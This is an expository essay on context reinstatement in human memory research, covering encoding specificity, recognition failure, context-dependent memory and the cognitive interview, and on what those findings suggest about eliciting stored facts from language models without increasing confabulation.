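# Context reinstatement as a way to elicit learned information from language models: accuracy and confabulation

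## Recall, confabulation and what a language model learns

Context reinstatement means restoring the conditions under which someone learned something to help them recall it. A witness who can't remember a face may recall it after picturing the street, the weather and what they were doing just before they saw it. Police interviewers use the technique in the cognitive interview, a way of questioning witnesses that draws on memory research. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a problem that looks similar. They learn from an enormous body of text but often fail to produce information it contained.

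A language model can get the wrong answer when asked where the band Oasis played its first show, yet correctly name the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, when given the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the club's name would appear. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a pattern that its WikiProfile benchmark showed to be common.

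Another of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money. The passage, which opens the article, gives the place and year of the band's founding (Glasgow, 1985), lists three founders who came from an earlier band, with their instruments, and ends at the word "bassist". The next words in the article are "Bobby Paterson". The passage doesn't contain this name, but it indicates that the answer is a musician, probably a Scottish one, and it rules out three names. Even a model that had never been trained on the article would therefore guess better with the passage than without it.

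When a model answers correctly after context is added, the context may have given it access to a fact it had stored, or may only have made it more likely to give some answer, true or false. If the context gives access to stored facts, restoring it is an easy way to get more correct answers. If it only makes an answer more likely, it will also produce plausible inventions that readers will have trouble telling from correct answers.

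### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists divide memory into three phases in which information is encoded, stored and retrieved. Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, notes that the distinction between storage and retrieval is fairly new, because classical learning theory, which was based mainly on animal research, did not separate the two. On that older view, a person who cannot recall something has lost it. Koriat gives two observations that make this hard to believe. When people tried to recall the same word list three times in a row, only about half the words came up in all three attempts, and a word missing from the first attempt could appear in the second. People who spent an hour a day trying to name their high-school classmates were still producing new names after ten hours.

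Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information *available* if it is stored in memory and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. Their experiment tested whether much of what people fail to recall is still available.

Each of 929 high-school students in and around Toronto heard a list of words once. The words were grouped by category, and the recording gave each category's name before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category. Half the students in each class then got an answer sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got a sheet with the category names printed on it. Both halves had heard the same recording, and nobody had told them that the sheets would differ, so any difference in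 their scores had to arise at retrieval.

The students with category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically reliable on eight. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where the names raised recall by 126%, from about 16 words to about 35. When the students with blank sheets were given the category names for a second attempt, they also recalled more words on almost every list, though not quite as many as the first group. After the first attempt, a tester would have scored those extra words as forgotten. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that what a person can retrieve under one set of conditions is no guide to what the person has stored.

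Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether guessing could explain the advantage of seeing category names, since anybody who sees the heading "weapons" can write "cannon" without remembering it. They used a list of 24 words in six categories, where the names gave the smallest reliable advantage. Students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than the others and got 1.7 more correct. According to published norms, people who hear a category name come up with a given word from this list about 5% of the time. If the 3.1 extra words were all guesses, about 0.16 of them would therefore be correct. The actual gain was about ten times that, although the check is rough because a student who has already written down the remembered words is not guessing at random from the whole category.

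The same students also wrote down more words that had never been on the list, an average of 2.6 compared with 1.2 for those with blank sheets. So the cue helped students recall stored words but also encouraged false ones. According to the encoding specificity principle, the best-known account of which cues work best, a cue works to the extent that the person encoded it together with the item.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

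A language model encodes information during training, mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage. The model processes a huge collection of documents and at each point predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable after that text. In the Love and Money article, the adjustment after "bassist" makes "Bobby" more probable given all the preceding text.

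*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes a model's knowledge as statistical associations between tokens, which training stores in the weights. When a user asks a question, the model computes which tokens are likely to follow the text, as it did in training. The opening of an article is a natural candidate for context reinstatement because it nearly reproduces the conditions under which training adjusted the weights.

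In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and so on, and tracked how it learned them. The model first learned which values were common overall. Its performance then stalled at the level it could reach without knowing anything about any individual. It began to attach the right values to the right people only after this plateau. The plateau lasted longer when the data included more people, almost in proportion to their number, which fits the idea that a model needs several biographies of a person before it can learn that person's birthplace.

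Zucchet and colleagues tested what the model knew about each person using sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They reserve the word "knowledge" for information that a model can use regardless of the form in which it appeared in training. Their experiment also showed a risk of confabulation, because as soon as the model acquired knowledge about the people in its training data, it began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared there.

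After pretraining, developers train the model further so that it answers questions instead of continuing documents. This later training can cover only a small part of what the model has stored. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that the later training must cover enough of the relations through which pretraining encoded the facts, and enough of the typical sentences expressing those relations, but not every fact. If it covers too few, a fact can be stored in the weights but remain inaccessible.

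Models learn most facts from running prose, but users ask for them in questions. In an experiment in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), a small model that had learned invented capitals almost perfectly as plain statements produced none of them when the request took the form of a list entry. A second model learned the same capitals from the same statements, but had first been trained to answer several forms of request about other facts, and it got 97.7% right. Larger commercial models have seen many kinds of request, and rewording a question made no detectable difference among the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested. At that scale, recall seems to depend more on whether the surrounding document is present and whether the question follows the same order as the source text.

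Terms from memory research fit language models imperfectly. A model's weights stay fixed once training stops, so it forgets nothing between learning a fact and being asked about it, although Zucchet and colleagues found that further training on new people quickly damaged what their model had stored about the old ones. Whether a fact is available may also be less of a yes-or-no question for a model than it was for the students in Toronto. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks. If that holds widely, some facts that look "stored but inaccessible" may be stored in a way that helps the model continue a document but is of little use for answering a question.

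### Four outcomes and one measure

When an interviewer asks what a man was wearing, a witness can do one of four things:

- describe his red coat correctly;
- misremember the coat and call it blue;
- describe a coat when he was not wearing one, which is a confabulation;
- say that they do not remember, which is an abstention.

Researchers who study witnesses count the two kinds of mistake separately when they score an interview. In *Rapport building and witness memory*, coders recorded an error if a witness called a brown bag black, and a confabulation if a witness reported an object or event that was never there. They could do this because they knew exactly what the witness had been shown.

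There is usually no such check on a model's answer. Suppose a model names James Grant as the bassist who helped form Love and Money, when Grant was in fact the band's singer and guitarist. The model may have stored the right name but produced a related one, which is like calling the red coat blue. It may have stored only that Grant belonged to the band and filled the gap with the one name it had. Or it may have learned the error from a mistaken document. The answer is the same in all three cases. The question also presupposes that there was a bassist, so any wrong name looks like a misremembered detail. An error like reporting a coat where there was none becomes visible only when someone asks about a thing that never existed.

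*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) warns against treating a wrong answer as definitive evidence that a model's parameters lack the fact. If the fact is missing, the developer needs more training data or a larger model, but if it is there and the question fails to elicit it, a better way of asking may be enough. Correct answers are ambiguous too, since some are lucky guesses, and a context that narrows the possible answers makes a correct guess more likely.

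Even without knowing the cause of each error, one can measure how far to trust the answers that a witness or a model gives. Output accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers given, with abstentions left out:

output accuracy = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, illustrate the difference between the quantity and accuracy of recall with a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. The witness has recalled 60% of the people, and output accuracy is 100% because everyone named was there. If the witness adds a fourth person who was not there, output accuracy drops to 75%, while the quantity recalled stays at 60%. The two measures can differ only when people are free to abstain. A test that requires an answer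 to every question gives the same figure for both, and many tests of language models nearly require this.

For Tulving and Pearlstone's list of 24 words in six categories, the category names raised the average number of correct words from 13.4 to 15.1 but lowered output accuracy from about 92% to about 85%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false word does. It does none in a list-learning experiment, but in a police interview it may send officers after the wrong person.

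Output accuracy alone cannot show whether added context has increased confabulation, because it counts giving the wrong colour for a coat and inventing a coat as equally wrong. It can also be high when a model rarely answers. A model that answers only one question in a hundred, and gets it right, scores 100%, so the score means little without the number of correct answers.

### One episode and many documents

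A witness recalls an episode, such as seeing a particular man on a particular street one afternoon. The students in Toronto also recalled an episode. They had known the word "cannon" for years, and their task was to recall that it was on the list they had just heard. A model is seldom in this position. A fact usually appears in many of its training documents, and training combines them all in the same weights without recording which document contributed what, or when. If a model can name the place where Oasis first played, its knowledge is more like an adult's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, which few people could trace to a particular day.

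When a fact appears in hundreds of documents, it is unclear which context to restore, because the opening of the Wikipedia article is only one setting among many. When a fact appears in only a handful, the article is much closer to being the place where the model learned it, so restoring that context would probably help more. The model also keeps no memory of the occasion on which it read something. If asked to think back to where it read a fact, it can still describe a source and a setting, but that description may be a confabulation.

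## What makes a retrieval cue work

A retrieval cue is anything present at recall that helps bring back a stored item. The category names that Tulving and Pearlstone printed on their answer sheets were effective cues, but the experiment could not show why. "Weapons" may have helped students recall "cannon" because they had heard the two words together a few minutes earlier, or because they had known for years that a cannon is a weapon. If cues work through long-standing associations, any closely related hint should help, and there is little point in reinstating the original context. But if they work because of what the person encoded at the time, that context may contain cues that nothing else can replace.

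### Weak cues and strong cues

Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, separated these explanations by pairing words with cues that rarely bring them to mind. Many people say "black" as the first word that comes to mind after hearing "white", but hardly anyone does after hearing "train", so Thomson and Tulving called "white" a strong cue for "black" and "train" a weak one. In published norms, the strong cues produced the target word from 42% of people on average, and the weak cues from 1%. Students studied lists of 24 words, and some students saw weak cues beside the words, such as "train" beside BLACK. They later tried to recall the words with the same weak cues, with strong cues they had not seen during study, or with no cues.

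Thomson expected the strong cues to help and designed the experiments to prove Tulving wrong. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), Thomson recalls avoiding Tulving, the assigned supervisor, for three months while running experiments that "would surely reveal [Tulving's] foolishness". The table gives the average number of words recalled in the first two experiments.

| How students studied the word | Cue at recall | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
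|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| Alone | Strong | 19.0 | 16.3 to 16.8 |
| Beside a weak cue | The same weak cue | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Beside a weak cue | None | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Beside a weak cue | Strong, not seen before | 13.9 | 5.4 to 5.5 |

The first experiment did not decide between encoding specificity and old associations. Strong cues added about three words to recall, although a strict version of the encoding specificity principle implies that "white" should not help someone who studied BLACK beside "train". But the strong cues helped these students much less than they helped students who had studied the words alone, and the benefit should have been equal if only old associations mattered.

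Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied each word as if it stood alone. So in the second experiment, they gave students two or three lists on which the weak cues from study always reappeared at recall, and the students learned to rely on them. Then they switched to strong cues without warning. This time, students recalled no more words with the strong cues than with no cue.

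The switch might simply have confused people, so a third experiment, with 24 students, listed the cues on the recall sheets in columns headed "old" and "new" to show which had changed. Students recalled 73% of the words they had studied beside weak cues when they saw those cues again, and 33% when they saw strong new ones. The experiment had no condition without cues, but 33% of a 24-word list is eight words, about as many as students had previously recalled without cues.

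One result from the third experiment fits the principle badly. Students who had studied words beside strong cues and were then given weak new cues recalled 3% of the words. Under the principle, new cues should be equally useless whether they are strong or weak, but strong new cues worked much better than weak ones. Thomson and Tulving acknowledged that this seemed more like an effect of old associations, and claimed only that the evidence favored their principle "on balance".

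Other researchers did not always get the same result. Leo Postman found in 1975 that strong new cues did help people recall words they had studied beside weak ones. Researchers have also disputed what the original experiments measured, because a student may think of "black" on seeing "white" but leave the line blank, not realising that "black" was on the list. Philip Higham argued in 2002 that researchers should separate whether the word comes to mind, whether the person can tell that it is right, and how willing the person is to report it. In reply, *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory* (2005) argued that changing the cue does affect whether the word comes to mind. The evidence as a whole supports a moderate version of the principle, in which encoding a word in one context makes cues from outside that context less effective but not useless.

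### Recalling a word without recognising it

A more surprising result came from Tulving and Thomson's *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Most people would expect recognition to be easier than recall, since in a recognition test the answer is on the page. Tulving and Thomson produced the opposite. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure, which had four phases:

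1. **Study.** Participants saw pairs such as "whisky–WATER" and learned the word in capitals. The experimenters told them that the word beside it might help them later.
2. **Generation.** Participants got a new word with a strong association to the target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. These often included the target, "water".
3. **Recognition.** They looked through the words they had just written and circled any that they remembered from the capitals in the first phase.
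4. **Cued recall.** They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to produce the word that had gone with it.

Participants recognised 24% of the target words they had written down themselves, but recalled 63% of the targets when given the original cues. Someone could write "water", decide that it had not been on the list, and a few minutes later recall it when given the cue "whisky".

Tulving and Thomson proposed that the participants had encoded WATER as something to drink, while "lake" made them think of it as something to swim in, so the same word on the page did not match what they had stored. On this view, even an exact copy of the answer is only a cue, and it can be less effective than "whisky".

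The effect varied widely between words. Participants recognised some targets, such as QUEEN and BUG, more than half the time. They never recognised others, including COLD, LIGHT and WATER, although at least 13 people had generated each one. Hannon and Craik suspected that recognition depended on whether the two cues brought out the same sense of the word. "Weak" describes a quality of character or body when paired with either "brave" or "strong", whereas the senses of "cold" are less alike when it is paired with "ground" and with "hot".

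An experiment with 60 students tested whether recognition fails because a word's sense changes between cues. The cues were either similar to the target in meaning or in contrast with it. For the target WOMAN, "milkmaid" and "female" were similar and "groom" and "man" were contrasting. When students studied a word with a contrasting cue and then generated it from another contrasting cue, they recognised 53% of the words. When the second cue was similar instead, they recognised 32%, which fits the hypothesis. But when they studied a word with a similar cue, they recognised 46% whichever kind of cue came second. A change of sense therefore seems to explain only part of recognition failure.

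### The generation-recognition account

The result directly challenged the generation-recognition theory of recall, which holds that a cue first brings some candidates to mind and the person then recognises one of them as correct. "Whisky" might suggest "glass", "Scotland" and "water", and the person picks "water" because it seems familiar from the list. Tulving and Thomson's participants regularly recalled words that they could not recognise, which should be impossible if recall includes recognition as its second step.

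Supporters of the theory revised it so that a word has a separate entry in memory for each of its senses. Studying "whisky–WATER" tags one of the entries for "water" as part of the list. "Whisky" leads to the tagged entry, but "lake" leads to one with no tag, so the person says that the word was not on the list. The revised theory explains the same results without assuming that people store a separate record of the moment they saw the pair.

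Language models keep no record of the occasion on which they learned something, so recognition failure would have little bearing on them if it depended on records of particular episodes. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, looked for the same failure in general knowledge, with no study phase. Muter gave 54 students a list of 32 surnames, half of them famous, and asked them to circle the names of people who had become famous before 1950. The students then tried to supply the same famous surnames from a first name and a short description. For Davis, they saw "Jefferson" and a mention of the president of the Confederacy.

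The students had failed to circle 53.4% of the names they later recalled, and this happened at least twice with each of the 16 names. Greater caution about circling names than about writing them down doesn't seem to explain this, because the students circled 78 names of people who were not famous but wrote down only 37 wrong names in the recall test.

Muter also compared the result with a formula that Tulving and Wiseman had fitted to 40 conditions from earlier word-list experiments. It predicts what share of the words people can recall they will also recognise, given their overall recognition rate *r*:

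share of recallable words recognised = *r* + 0.5 × (*r* − *r*²)

If people recognise 40% of all the words, for example, the formula predicts that they will recognise 52% of the words they can recall. If people could recognise every word they can recall, the figure would be 100% whatever the value of *r*. The famous names fell close to the same curve as the word lists, so cues appear to matter in much the same way whether people are remembering an episode or drawing on general knowledge.

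A later experiment suggests why. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, compared common surnames such as Cooper with surnames such as Kierkegaard that did not appear in the Toronto telephone directory. The 24 students recognised almost the same proportion of each kind, 46% and 47%. But among the names they could recall, they had failed to recognise about 35% of the common ones and only 1.4% of the unusual ones. A student who knows of any Kierkegaard probably knows of just one. "Cooper" might bring to mind a neighbour or a classmate, and the student needs "James Fenimore" and *The Last of the Mohicans* to think of the novelist.

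The revised generation-recognition theory predicts this result, but the argument has continued. Tulving and Watkins had earlier found the usual recognition failure with words that have a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus". Muter replied that there are many kinds of cactus, so even that word may have several entries in memory. Whichever theory is right, the results with famous names suggest that context helps most when the words of a question could lead to several things in memory, and adds little when a name leads to only one.

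### Returning to the place of learning

In these experiments the cue was part of the material, and the experimenters encouraged people to attend to it. But someone learning a list can completely ignore the room they are in. According to *Reinstating verbal memories with virtual contexts* (2019), early researchers struggled to show that surroundings affected human recall at all, until Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley published their experiment with divers in 1975.

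Godden and Baddeley played lists of 36 unrelated words to divers who were either on the shore or underwater. The divers then tried to recall the words in the same place or in the other one. They recalled more words in the place where they had learned them, whether that was on land or underwater. The experiment became the standard example of context-dependent memory.

*The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (Murre, 2021) reports a replication that did not find the original effect. Sixteen divers heard lists on land or underwater and recalled them four minutes later, with each diver completing all four combinations of places. They recalled no more when the two places matched. Another researcher, Sean Mackinnon, then pointed out that the analysis should have accounted for the same divers appearing in every condition and for the order in which they completed the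 conditions. Murre's 2022 addendum reports that the corrected analysis strengthened the conclusion that the replication had failed. An experiment with 16 divers could easily miss a small effect, but the result is reason to doubt that the effect is as large and dependable as the textbook example implies.

The best estimate of how much setting affects memory comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Steven Smith and Edward Vela (2001). People tested in the setting where they had learned scored an average of 0.28 standard deviations higher than people tested elsewhere. This advantage is real but small. A typical person tested in the original setting would do better than about 61% of the people tested elsewhere, compared with 50% if setting had no effect. Smith and Vela also found that people could get some of the advantage by imagining the original setting, which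 is what a cognitive interviewer asks a witness to do.

Surroundings seem to matter more when people connect them with what they are learning. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments* (Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues, 2020), people learned about items in a virtual underwater world or on a virtual Mars. They recalled more in the world where they had studied, and the advantage was larger for items they had judged relevant to that world. This fits the encoding specificity principle, since a person who thinks about how an object would be useful on Mars encodes Mars as part of the memory, while someone who hears an arbitrary word underwater may not encode the water with it.

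The average may also be small because most twentieth-century studies presented many items in a single place (Smith and Handy, 2014). If someone learns 36 words on a beach, the beach is a cue for all 36, so it can remind the person of the list but cannot help much in recalling any particular word.

### Why a better match can fail to help

Psychologists often summarise this research by saying that recall improves as the conditions at retrieval become more like those at encoding. Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argued that this confuses a correlation with a cause. A closer match usually helps, but only because it usually makes the wanted memory easier to tell from its rivals. When a closer match makes the rivals fit better too, there is no reason to expect recall to improve.

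Nairne's objection is compatible with the original principle, which says that a cue must have been part of what the person encoded. It does not follow that adding more of what they encoded will keep improving recall. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, express the argument as a ratio:

chance of retrieving the target = match between cue and target ÷ sum of the matches between cue and every candidate, including the target

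Suppose someone met four people at a party and is trying to remember the name of the one who keeps bees. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity, each extra piece of context raises the match score of every person it fits by 3 points.

| Cue | Match with the beekeeper | Match with each of the three others | Chance of retrieving the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps bees | 4 | 1 | 4 ÷ 7 = 57% |
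| Keeps bees, plus the house and the music | 7 | 4 | 7 ÷ 19 = 37% |
| Keeps bees, plus the wine they spilled on the sofa | 7 | 1 | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |

The house and the music were present at all four introductions, so thinking of them raises the match with the beekeeper from 4 to 7 but lowers the chance of retrieving the right name. Thinking of the spilled wine raises the match by the same amount and improves the chance, because only the beekeeper's introduction included it.

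Shared context doesn't help to choose between the four names, but whether it does harm depends on how the parts of a cue combine. Some models of memory multiply them. If the house and the music doubled every match, the beekeeper would score 8 and the others 2 each, so the chance of recalling the beekeeper would stay at 57%.

Poirier and colleagues tested whether adding matching cues could make retrieval worse. In most of their experiments, participants learned four targets, such as nonsense words, each with a set of three cues, such as geometric shapes. Some shapes went with one target and others with two. Participants then saw one or more of the shapes and had to identify the target. Adding a shape they had learned with the target could slow them down if it also belonged to another target. The experiments mainly measured response time, because participants were trained thoroughly enough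 to make few mistakes. The results therefore show that a closer match can make retrieval less efficient, but not how often it leads to wrong answers.

Accuracy falls when one cue serves many items, an effect memory researchers call cue overload. Poirier and colleagues describe an experiment in which Craik and Tulving used the same cue for one, four or eight targets. People retrieved fewer of the targets as the number sharing a cue rose.

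The ratio also matters for confabulation because it divides 100% among the candidates in memory, leaving nothing for "I don't know". If the person at the party never caught the beekeeper's name, the other three names share the whole 100%, and the best-fitting one comes to mind instead. The formula describes which candidate comes to mind, but not the decision whether to report it. Restoring a familiar setting can affect that decision too, for instance by making people accept items they never studied.

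### Predictions for restored context

The research on cues gives three predictions about when restoring context should improve recall.

Context should help when it is distinctive, meaning that the person or model encoded it with the wanted fact but not with many similar facts. The opening of the article on Love and Money is distinctive because it combines a city, a year and three musicians' names. That combination probably occurs in few other places, and where it does, Bobby Paterson's name is likely to be nearby.

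Generic context should do little for accuracy. An instruction to recall an encyclopedia article about a band restores context that was present when the model learned the fact, but the same context was present for thousands of other bands. A language model chooses its next token through a ratio much like Nairne's. It computes a score for each candidate, applies an exponential function to the scores, and divides each result by the total. Context that raises the scores of all the plausible names equally does not change their relative odds. If it does not also raise the score of "I don't know", the model will answer more often, but its answers will be no more likely to be right.

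Context should add little when the question already contains a cue that singles out the answer. Memory researchers call this outshining, after the way a full moon makes stars hard to see. Smith and Vela found that the effect of surroundings shrank when people had other cues during the test. Similarly, Godden and Baddeley found in 1980 that it made no difference whether divers were on land or underwater when they only had to recognise words instead of recalling them. A question about Kierkegaard's philosophy should therefore gain less from restored context than a question about someone named Cooper.

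## How the cognitive interview restores context, and what it gains

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher added a request to the cognitive interview: the detective asks the witness to imagine the scene of the crime as it was, including the weather, the crowd and the fear. A detective can seldom take a witness back to the scene, and these conditions would have changed anyway. Smith and Vela's meta-analysis suggests that imagining a setting brings some of the benefit of being there.

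Thinking of the shop, the shouting and the fear should help a witness recall the right episode, because little else in the witness's life is associated with them. They may help less with a single detail, such as the colour of a jacket, because they are associated with everything the witness saw during the crime, just as a beach is associated with every word on a list learned there.

### What the interviewer asks the witness to do

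Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues (1986), in *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime*, base the interview on two principles. A cue works better the more elements it shares with the stored memory, and one cue may reach a detail that another misses. From these they derived four instructions for the interviewer to read to the witness:

- picture the circumstances of the incident again;
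- report everything, including details that seem unimportant;
- go through the events in different orders, for instance backwards;
- describe them from other perspectives, such as that of another person who was there.

In context reinstatement, the interviewer asks the witness to picture the circumstances of the event. The witness is asked to think first about what the place looked like, with examples such as rooms, furniture, vehicles, weather, lighting, smells and nearby people, and then about how they felt and reacted at the time. The interviewer names these kinds of details but doesn't describe them. Tulving and Pearlstone's students could guess "cannon" from the heading "weapons", but a witness who hears "think about the weather" can't tell from that what the weather was. A correct answer after this instruction is therefore better evidence of memory than a correct answer after a category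 name.

Police interviewers now give the instruction at greater length. *Drawing to Remember* (Dando, 2013) describes a version taught to police in the UK. Witnesses close their eyes and listen to more than 20 short instructions, silently building up a picture of the scene and of their state of mind. They start to describe the event only after the last instruction. In Dando's experiment, the interviewer paused for ten seconds after each instruction.

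A witness in a cognitive interview hears other instructions besides the one to restore context. In the original wording of "report everything", the interviewer explains that some people hold back information because they doubt that it matters, and asks the witness to edit nothing out. This instruction is about importance, not certainty, but a witness could easily take it as permission to mention things they are unsure of. The interviewers in Dando's experiment also told witnesses "please don't guess", and to say so if they couldn't remember, which would discourage that. Extra errors in a cognitive interview may therefore come simply from a lower reporting threshold, and a low number of errors may be partly due to the warning against guessing.

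In 1992 Fisher and Geiselman published an enhanced version of the interview. *An Empirical Test of the 'Mnemonic Components' of the Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Cronin and colleagues, 1996) describes it as adding principles for communicating better with the witness and for making context reinstatement work well. The name "cognitive interview" has therefore referred to different packages at different times, and a study of the whole package gives little evidence about any one instruction in it.

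### The Los Angeles experiments

The experiment that established the cognitive interview's reputation, first published in 1985, compared it with ordinary police questioning and with hypnosis, which some detectives were then using on witnesses. Geiselman and colleagues showed 89 students one of four films that the Los Angeles Police Department used in training. The films were about four minutes long and included a bank robbery and a liquor-store holdup. At least one person died in each film. About 48 hours later, 17 experienced investigators, including police detectives and polygraph specialists, interviewed the students one at a time.

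All the interviewers asked for an account in the student's own words, then asked specific questions. The standard group otherwise interviewed as they normally would. The cognitive group explained the four instructions beforehand and left a list of them in view. The researchers checked each detail against the film and counted incorrect and confabulated details separately.

| Average per witness | Cognitive interview | Standard interview |
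|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 41.15 | 29.40 |
| Incorrect details | 7.30 | 6.10 |
| Confabulated details | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Output accuracy, from these averages | 84% | 82% |

Students in the hypnosis group recalled about 38 correct details, which did not differ reliably from the cognitive group's count. The three groups also did not differ reliably in incorrect or confabulated details.

The cognitive interview elicited 40% more correct details than the standard one. Its interviewers asked fewer questions, about 55 compared with 69, so persistence does not explain the gain. The cognitive group was still ahead when the researchers scored only the 20 most important facts in each of two films. Geiselman and colleagues argued that witnesses who were just trying to be more helpful would also have produced more incorrect details.

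Witnesses given the cognitive interview did produce slightly more wrong details of both kinds, an average of 8.0 compared with 6.5 in the standard interview, but the difference was too small to be reliable with about 30 people in each group. Of the roughly 13 additional details the cognitive interview brought out, 89% were correct, a higher proportion than in the standard interview as a whole. If witnesses had just been reporting whatever they half remembered, that proportion would probably have been lower.

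The gain was smaller when the researchers repeated the comparison with 51 people who were not students, including custodians and secretaries. Nine police detectives interviewed them. Witnesses in the cognitive group recalled about six more correct details (roughly 17%) than those in the standard group, again with no reliable difference in errors.

Another of their experiments tested whether the interview makes people easier to mislead, as critics suspected hypnosis did. Two intruders, one carrying a blue backpack, interrupted a class of 42 students and took the projector. Two days later, some students answered a question that mentioned a "green backpack", and the researchers afterwards asked them what colour it had been. They planted false information about a name and a pair of trousers in the same way. Of the students who had received misleading information, 49% of the cognitive group repeated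 it and 31% answered "I don't know", compared with 60% and 25% of the standard group. Each gap amounts to only one or two students, so the results are weak evidence that the interview protects people, but they do count against the idea that it makes them more suggestible.

### Results across many studies

*The cognitive interview* (1999), a meta-analysis by Günter Köhnken and colleagues, combined 55 comparisons from 42 studies, with nearly 2,500 interviewees. People who had a cognitive interview gave more correct details than those who had a control interview, by 0.87 standard deviations, which means a typical person in the cognitive group outscored about 81% of the control group. They also gave more incorrect details, by 0.28 standard deviations. With this many interviewees, that difference was statistically reliable, so the small rise in errors that the 1985 experiment could not confirm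 appears to be real.

Output accuracy was 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for standard ones. The two effect sizes don't directly measure the ratio of correct details to wrong ones, because each compares a difference with how much people vary on that particular count, so they might suggest a larger improvement in accuracy. An investigator can trust each detail from a cognitive interview about as much as one from a standard interview, but will have more details to check, including a somewhat larger number of wrong ones.

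Amina Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser found a similar pattern in a later meta-analysis (2010), with a large gain in correct details, a small rise in errors and no difference in confabulation. This suggests that the extra mistakes are mostly wrong details, such as calling a red coat blue, rather than inventions, such as describing a coat nobody wore, although confabulations are so rare in these experiments (well under one per witness in Los Angeles) that a real increase would be hard to detect.

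Some individual studies did find an increase in confabulation. Memon, Cronin and colleagues mention an experiment in which nine- and ten-year-olds given the enhanced cognitive interview reported many more correct details, but also many more confabulated ones. The interviewers in the cognitive group had also asked twice as many questions, which could account for both increases. Memon and colleagues also complain that researchers had not fully explained what they counted as a confabulated detail, which makes it hard to compare figures across studies.

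Two patterns in the 1999 meta-analysis bear on context. First, the gain in correct details was larger for staged events than for films, and larger still when the interviewees had taken part in the event. One would expect this if restored context explains the gain, because participants can think back to sounds, smells and their own movements, whereas someone who watched a film of a robbery was sitting in a lecture hall. But people may also just remember live events in ways that suit a longer interview. Second, the enhanced version produced more errors than the original. Since the original already included context reinstatement, some of the additional errors probably come from what Fisher and Geiselman added later.

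### How much of the gain belongs to context

Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of context reinstatement. In the early experiments, the control interviewers used ordinary police methods, and some had no interview training. The cognitive interviewers differed from them in four instructions at once. These instructions are also long and make the task sound important, so even a witness who ignored their content might have tried harder.

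Geiselman and colleagues made the first attempt to separate the parts. They showed 60 students a videotape of the bank robbery and, five minutes later, gave them 20 minutes to write down what they remembered. They asked a control group only to write down as many facts as possible. The other groups received the same request together with the context instruction, with "report everything", or with all four instructions. The control group averaged 17.7 correct details, the context group 23.3 and the group with all four instructions 27.7. Context reinstatement by itself therefore produced a gain about 56% as large as that of the full set. It may not account for 56% of the full set's gain, however, because "report everything" also improved recall by itself and the two gains may overlap.

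Memon and colleagues suspected that motivation explained such results, so they told their control group to try harder. A stranger interrupted a biology lesson to ask 68 students, aged 17 and 18, for help with a questionnaire. Between 10 and 14 days later, each student described the event freely, then tried again after hearing one of four instructions: reinstate the context, change perspective, change the order of events, or try harder. In a second experiment, 68 children aged five to nine watched two strangers act out a poem in a school assembly. The children practiced using the instructions to recall brushing their teeth before an interviewer asked them about the assembly.

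| Experiment | What the control group had to do | Correct: control | Correct: context alone | Wrong: control | Wrong: context alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiselman and colleagues, students | Write down as much as possible | 17.7 | 23.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Memon and colleagues, students | Try harder | 31.4 | 25.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Memon and colleagues, children | Try harder | 19.0 | 16.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

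In both of Memon and colleagues' experiments, the context group recalled fewer correct details than the group told to try harder, though neither difference was reliable. Among the students, those who pictured the scene gave reliably fewer details about where people and things were than those told to try harder (an average of 0.28 against 1.00), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

These results may understate the benefit of reinstating context. The students had already given one full account before they heard the instruction, so it could only help them recall what they had left out. People also tend to recall something new on a second attempt, whatever the instruction. And with between 14 and 19 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the averages favoured the control group, and they count somewhat against the view that context reinstatement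 is the main reason the interview works.

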